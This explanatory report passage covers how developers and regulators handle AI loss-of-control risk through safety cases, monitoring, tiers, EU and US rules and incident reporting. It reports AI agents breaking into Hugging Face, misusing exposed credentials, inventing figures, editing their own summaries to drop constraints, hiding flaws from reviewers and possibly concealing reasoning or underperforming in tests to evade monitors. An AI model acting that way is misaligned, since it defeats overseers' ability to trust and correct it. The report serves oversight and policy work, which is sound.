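Severity is also harder to judge. An aircraft manufacturer knows roughly how many people a crash could kill, but the same AI model might summarise a letter for one customer and rewrite a power company's software for another. Severity levels would therefore make more sense for a particular use and set of permissions than for a model as a whole.

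AI developers also have less time to learn from experience. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, but a new AI model may replace the old one within months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially since risks now emerge during development. The institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, so an AI counterpart to DO-178C is probably some way off.

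### Matching safeguards to the danger

Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, which audited 12 companies' frameworks, proposed in 2025 that developers use pairs of indicators. A *risk indicator* tracks something that makes harm more likely, such as how often the coding agent gets a hidden flaw past a reviewer in tests. A *control indicator* tracks how well a safeguard works, such as the share of those flaws that the monitor catches. The developer decides in advance how well the safeguard must work if the risk indicator reaches a certain level. An ordinary capability threshold might only require the developer to have a monitor, without specifying how much it must catch.

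Suppose the agent gets 10% of its flaws past the reviewer in tests and the monitor catches 95% of those. Then 0.5% of the flaws get past both. If the next model gets 40% past the reviewer, the monitor must catch 98.75% of them to keep the total at 0.5%. The developer can work this out without estimating the probability of disaster.

However, the number of flaws that get through also depends on how often the agent tries to get them through. The developer would therefore also need an indicator of the agent's propensity to try, and the tests discussed earlier are particularly poor at predicting that in real use.

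Campos and colleagues would choose the levels so that the remaining risk stays within a limit the developer has set, preferably a numerical one. A developer that can't estimate the risk could instead require each new model to be no more dangerous, on the available indicators, than a system people have already accepted. This is a weaker standard, because the accepted system may have avoided harm only by luck, but outsiders can at least check whether the developer has met it.

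### What a safety case adds

A developer can pass all its tests and still be unable to explain why that makes the system safe. A safety case is meant to supply that explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for years, but the paper calls the debate about frontier AI safety cases "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, so they may have to explain this before training it.

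For the coding agent, a safety case might claim that the agent won't permanently damage the codebase during three months of use inside the company. The developer could support this with three further claims:

- The agent can't change live systems without an engineer's approval.
- The monitor and the reviewers together catch 99 of 100 planted flaws.
- Staff can restore the code from backups that the agent can't reach.

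The evidence would include the permission settings, the test results and a rehearsal in which staff restored the code. The developer would also have to state its assumptions, for example that the agent's own flaws would resemble the planted ones.

This argument contains a detection rate but no probability of disaster. A critic should examine the backups especially closely, because they would still limit the damage if the monitor did much worse in practice than in tests. "Acceptably safe" here means that the company can undo any damage. That standard works for many deviations, but not for strict loss of control, since nobody can recover from it.

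The argument also becomes harder to make as models improve. A developer may be able to show that a weak model can't do serious harm. For a more capable model, the developer has to show that the safeguards would stop the harm. If the model might be able to defeat the safeguards, the developer has to argue that it wouldn't try, which relies on the uncertain evidence about propensity.

### Risk ratings in words

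Anthropic uses this sort of argument in its risk reports to reach a verdict in words. In a pilot report published in October 2025, it considered whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. It based this rating partly on tests that found no sign of consistent dangerous goals. It also argued that the model was poor at carrying out complicated plans in secret, and that the company's monitoring and security would make sustained sabotage difficult.

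Readers can interpret "very low" very differently, as the NATO officers did when they translated such phrases into percentages, and nobody can compare it with a numerical limit. But the supporting claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. The rating would lose much of its support if a later model could make complicated plans without revealing them in its reasoning, or if investigators found serious misconduct that Anthropic's monitoring had missed. It would also need revising if Anthropic gave the model much wider access, even if the model hadn't changed.

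A rating or a decision about when to continue is more useful if the company states in advance what would change it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November 2026 to January to improve security and alignment, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Outsiders can't judge whether the delay is long enough unless they know what would satisfy Anthropic.

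### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

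OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track how often a model recognises a test, and set limits that block further work. They should also test their own sandboxes for weaknesses and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. Live monitoring should have high *recall*, meaning it catches a large share of the actual misconduct.

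High recall isn't enough by itself. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 10,100 alerts, only 99 of them real. If they had time to examine 1,000 alerts chosen at random, they would find about ten of the 100 harmful actions, so a safety case that reported only the 99% would greatly exaggerate the protection.

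Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's Control Room system can block a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room becomes unavailable, all the jobs it controls lose access to the models. The need for it had become clear in September, when a reviewer acknowledged an alert about a model's unauthorised internet access but the run continued for about two and a half hours,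 according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Stopping time is a good control indicator because staff can measure it in a drill without knowing how often they will need to stop a job. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system has decided to stop the job. Under the targets OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, raising and checking an alert could take up to an hour before that decision.

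### Four layers at OpenAI

In its November account, OpenAI describes four layers of protection: alignment (training a model to behave as intended), isolation in sandboxes, safeguards that block certain actions, and monitoring. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and gives the model no live internet access. Later, employees and customers need the model to have wider access, so alignment and limits on the surrounding system become more important. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review, in which OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

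The layers aren't fully independent. Monitoring works better if a model writes down its intentions in its reasoning, and training affects how openly it does so. A model that learned to conceal its aims could therefore defeat the alignment and monitoring layers together. Isolation depends less on the model's honesty, so it complements both. OpenAI tests isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape. This measures the safeguard directly, although a model that held back would make the isolation look stronger than it is.

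Evidence about alignment is harder to collect. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't put a model in every possible situation, so it combines fixed tests with observation of real use and automated auditing. Fixed tests mainly cover problems that people already know about. Observation can miss rare failures, and safeguards that block actions hide what a model would have done without them. In the audits, AI agents repeatedly change a task to look for misconduct. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The audits are good at finding what can go wrong, but they can't show how often failures would occur in ordinary use, because they deliberately search for them.

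Tests can also overstate how often models fail. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might have expected them to behave better when they knew they were being watched. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, even though the failure rates in the tests didn't match those in real use.

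### Paperwork and independent challenge

A common objection to safety cases is that they can become paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In a 2009 official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case largely as a paperwork exercise and missed serious dangers that it should have revealed.

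An AI developer could make the same mistake, particularly if its staff write the safety case after the company has decided to go ahead. They would have a strong incentive to collect evidence in favour of that decision and little reason to look for problems. Giving several managers a veto may help, but they also work for the company and may want the model to succeed as much as the staff who wrote the safety case.

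The usual remedy is to have independent people challenge the argument. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo will assess four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from its announcement. In plain terms, they are that:

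- training didn't give models an incentive to subvert oversight
- strong tests don't provoke them into doing so
- they haven't tried it during use inside OpenAI
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These would fit well into a safety case, and they show why an assessor has to consider the claims together. If monitors couldn't detect the reasoning behind an attempt, a lack of recorded attempts would be only weak evidence that none had happened.

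The other assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company may have missed. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests, with access to safety case documents. Goodfire will help analyse models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its role is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

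The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

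Mowshowitz welcomes the work and considers all four assessors good choices, but he argues that the arrangement falls well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The assessments are short pilots, and the assessors can't read the company's internal messaging system or speak freely to anyone they choose. His most important criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor with access to the records could check some of this without estimating any risk, for example by comparing the research jobs OpenAI ran with the safety cases it had approved for them.

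## What do laws and public bodies require for a risk that cannot be quantified?

Companies disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and regulators in Europe and the United States have mostly not required them to give a numerical probability. Instead, they require developers to look for the danger, explain how they manage it and report what goes wrong. Regulators can impose these requirements without being invited, whereas OpenAI could limit what its outside assessors examined because it had invited them in.

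### Whom the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice's section on these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urge the European Commission to stay focused on the most advanced ones.

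The duties are compulsory, but companies may show that they comply with the Act without following the Code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, for example by requesting information, seeking access to a model or recalling it.

### From a list of risks to a decision

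The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, while leaving the developer to identify which other risks from its model are systemic. A signatory therefore can't omit loss of control on the grounds that the studies are immature, the reason Cohere gave for omitting autonomy and self-replication. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that no company's framework covered all four risks comprehensively at the time, and that Meta's omitted loss of control.

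The developer then writes scenarios for how people could lose control of the model. For the coding agent, these might include a hidden change that disables the monitor. The Code lists factors to consider, including a model's ability to evade oversight, its tendency to resist changes to its goals, and the tools it can reach. The developer also gathers outside evidence, such as incident records and expert opinion, and tests the model.

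Developers must ensure that these tests have external validity, minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, and match the test conditions to the model's expected use. They must usually also bring in independent evaluators. Current methods may not be able to meet these requirements, since Uuk and colleagues found no study of loss of control with high external validity. But the Code accepts fairly modest evidence of external validity, such as a record of how the test environment differs from real use, so a developer can comply by describing a test's weakness without fixing it.

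Next, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, even if nobody can calculate the probability of losing control. The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a developer could give percentage ranges and amounts of damage in euros, or write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

Describing a risk in words is a sensible way to avoid invented numbers, but it makes estimates hard to compare because people interpret words such as "unlikely" so differently. A developer also couldn't simply copy "weakly plausible" from Uuk and colleagues, since that label isn't a probability.

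The Code is stricter about how a signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level, but it doesn't have to give a numerical probability. For most other systemic risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk, but the Code doesn't allow this for loss of control.

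The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. Suppose the coding agent reaches a tier when it gets 20% of its hidden flaws past a reviewer. It now gets 16% past, but better prompts have raised earlier models' scores by up to a third. The same improvement would raise this agent's score to about 21%, so the developer should treat the tier as reached. The developer can decide this without knowing how likely a disaster is.

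If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds with developing, selling or using the model. It must explain its decision, and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. This explanation resembles a safety case. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did.

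The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely. In practice, this only means that developers should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Under the Code, they should also forecast when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. This forecast is about capability rather than catastrophe, so people can later check it.

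One exemption is less cautious. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model", scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and shows no other sign of greater risk. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having had the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Evidence about loss of control is scarce, so a lack of such grounds may only mean that nobody has looked closely.

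### OpenAI's tiers for loss of control

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows how one company puts these rules into practice. Its three tiers for loss of control each combine skill at working alone with skill at evading oversight.

| Tier | Working alone | Evading oversight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but falls short of human experts | Deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Underperforms subtly in a test when instructed to |
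| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought | Inserts hidden flaws that survive expert review |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion | Acquires resources despite active countermeasures |

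OpenAI first uses automated tests, with performance levels chosen in advance, to assess whether a model has reached a tier. These tests can help rule a tier out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI then makes an overall judgement that takes in other evidence, such as experts' attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour and evaluations by outside organisations. It treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

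Tier 2 is fairly easy to turn into a test. OpenAI could ask a model to hide flaws in software and count how many get past expert reviewers. It is less clear how the company would rate a model that met only half the description. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, kept up an attack for days but wrote openly about their plans.

Tier 3 poses a deeper problem because OpenAI defines it partly by the failure of monitoring. A model that can hide its evasion from every monitor might also hide this ability in a test and appear to belong in Tier 1. A test that found no such ability would be reassuring only if OpenAI had other reasons to think the model was trying its best. Tier 3 therefore seems to call for safeguards unless tests rule out the danger, which is the approach OpenAI took with Astra.

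OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially. This is an honest description of the science, but it doesn't fit easily with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. The public document doesn't assign particular safeguards to each tier, but it is only a summary, and the AI Office is entitled to the full version.

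OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework treats long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which the company sets no thresholds. In the document it wrote for regulators, closely related abilities help to define the tiers. This is probably because the Code, unlike the company's own criteria, requires tiers for loss of control. Advances in the science between April 2025 and May 2026 can't explain the difference, since OpenAI still describes most of the tiers as exploratory.

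The newer document also sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which includes some disasters that would count as deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale.

OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, but it expresses these estimates as tiers where feasible. A tier describes what a model can do but gives little information about how often the model would do it unasked or how well the safeguards would work, so it is at best a partial estimate of the risk.

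### State laws in America

The same document is OpenAI's response to SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. "Foreseeable and material" is a legal standard and doesn't correspond to any specific probability.

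SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also give the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Internal use matters for loss of control because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone else has used it. The law doesn't require an independent audit, but developers must describe how they use outside evaluators.

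California's reporting rules explicitly include loss of control. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a loss of control that causes death or injury, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, even if nobody is hurt. The duty to report deception applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer therefore still has to make some judgement about the size of the risk before it knows whether to report the deception.

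New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would define loss of control much more broadly. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, the bill's definition covers systems that act against human instructions, exceed their intended scope or subvert oversight. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate such scenarios. A definition this broad would probably include the agent that deleted a company's database. It would help officials collect cases, but they would need to separate minor mishaps from serious warnings.

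### What NIST asks people to write down

NIST's guidance is voluntary for companies. The agency warns that an unmeasured risk isn't necessarily high or low, which is a reason not to score loss of control as either for lack of data.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations begin with the most significant risks and document any that they will not or cannot measure. They also consider how to track risks for which good measurement techniques don't yet exist.

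The coding agent's developer might record that it has tested whether the agent can hide flaws but doesn't know how often the agent would do so in real use. It could add why the available tests can't measure how often this would happen, and which findings would lead it to revisit the question. An engineer who later wanted to give the agent wider access would then see that nobody had measured the frequency, instead of assuming that the tests had found nothing wrong.

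Documenting a gap protects people only if someone acts on it. NIST's framework covers mitigation under "manage", but NIST can't penalise a company that documents the gap and carries on, and it doesn't intend the framework's list of actions as a checklist. The agency is now revising the framework.

### Reporting what goes wrong

Governments can require developers to report incidents without estimating how likely the next one is. Under the EU Code, the deadline depends on the type of harm. Developers have two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. They have ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of certain fundamental rights. They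 must also submit a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

These deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI's staff traced the Hugging Face break-in to their own agents about a week after it happened, so if the five-day rule had applied, the five days would have started only then. A developer with poor monitoring can report an incident late without missing a deadline, or never discover the incident.

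Some warning signs also fall outside the Code's categories. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. Company officials knew but decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation described in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the European categories either. Even when developers report under the Code, their reports go to officials and not to the public.

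On 16 September, OpenAI addressed part of this gap with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a case, and staff then decide whether to publish it and how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. The Hugging Face incident would have been one, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, so the most serious cases may take the longest to reach the public.

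OpenAI published six cases with the policy, the oldest from October 2025. In one, a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented them. In another, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

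OpenAI warns that these reports don't show how often models misbehave. If the 27 edits came from 1,000 summaries, the rate would be 2.7%, but if they came from ten million, it would be less than 0.0003%. The reports are more useful for showing developers what to look for, since several cases repeat a pattern from the Hugging Face incident, in which agents used outside or shared systems to exchange information. Comparing companies would also require a shared standard for what counts as an incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry has no such standard in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company says it is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

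### Warning levels

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn of attacks whose probability they can't calculate, so they list signs that an attack might be coming and watch for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method to loss of control. They distinguish an *indicator*, a kind of behaviour that could signal trouble, from an *indication*, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

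The evidence then determines a warning level.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
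| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

With such a scale, people who disagree about the chance of extinction can still agree that an incident has happened. A government could decide in advance how to respond to each level, for example with more frequent inspections at Level 3.

But the levels depend heavily on the difference between tests and real use, which the incidents of 2026 blurred. Taken by itself, the break-in at Hugging Face could count as Level 1 because it began in a test, or as a higher level because it affected a real company. A better rule would consider whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the test.

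The scale also gives little information about the quality of the evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed systems, but Uuk and colleagues are more cautious about several of the same behaviours. A low level could be misleading, because a model that was good at concealment would produce few indications. Officials should therefore treat a rise in the level as a reason to act, but not treat a low level as proof of safety.

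### Emergency plans

An AI developer can plan for an emergency without estimating how likely it is, just as a building's owner can plan for a fire. The developer of the coding agent needs to know who can shut it down at night, how staff will communicate if the agent has access to their messages, and which backups it can't reach. The developer can test all of this in a drill.

OpenAI's incident response plan covers detecting a possible incident, judging its severity, informing the right teams, containing the damage and finding the cause. An automated alert, an employee's concern, a user's complaint or a call from a regulator or journalist can trigger it. Deciding when to use such a plan may be the difficult part, since OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert in June.

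Governments may be less prepared. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two simulated crises that included elements of a loss of control incident, and found a real gap in people's understanding of the possible consequences. Exercises like these are cheap and would also help officials prepare for ordinary cyberattacks. They are much less useful for strict loss of control, because an emergency plan helps only while people can still carry it out.

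### Can anyone enforce these duties?

A common objection is that a duty without a measurable standard is hard to enforce. The Code often requires measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art", and companies can disagree about what these words mean. When METR (2025) wrote a model framework for developers, it had to state how it interpreted one of the Code's basic requirements. The Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks, including loss of control, as still in development. If a developer rates loss of control as "unlikely", the AI Office has no accepted estimate that could prove it wrong.

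The objection is weaker for duties about what a developer does. Officials can check whether a developer assessed loss of control, defined risk tiers, brought in independent evaluators and reported an incident within five days. Suppose one developer never tests whether its agent can hide flaws, while another finds that 30% of the flaws its agent hides get past reviewers and declares this acceptable. The AI Office can easily show that the first developer broke the rules. To act against the second, it would have to show that the developer's reasons for accepting 30% were inadequate, which takes expertise and time.

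The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody at the office had the job of following developments in frontier AI. They also called for regular reviews of the rules, for example every two years.

California avoids part of the problem by holding large developers to their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. An investigator only has to establish what a company promised and whether it kept the promise. But this gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to monitoring every agent and stopping suspicious runs within an hour is easier to penalise than one that promises "appropriate" monitoring. Legal minimum requirements would reduce the advantage of vague promises, and they could specify actions such as monitoring without specifying a probability.

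The Hugging Face incident may show how far these laws reach. By September 2026, California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it, and 15 states had demanded that evidence be preserved. Because nobody was hurt, OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in, but investigators could still ask whether the company followed the framework it published in May.
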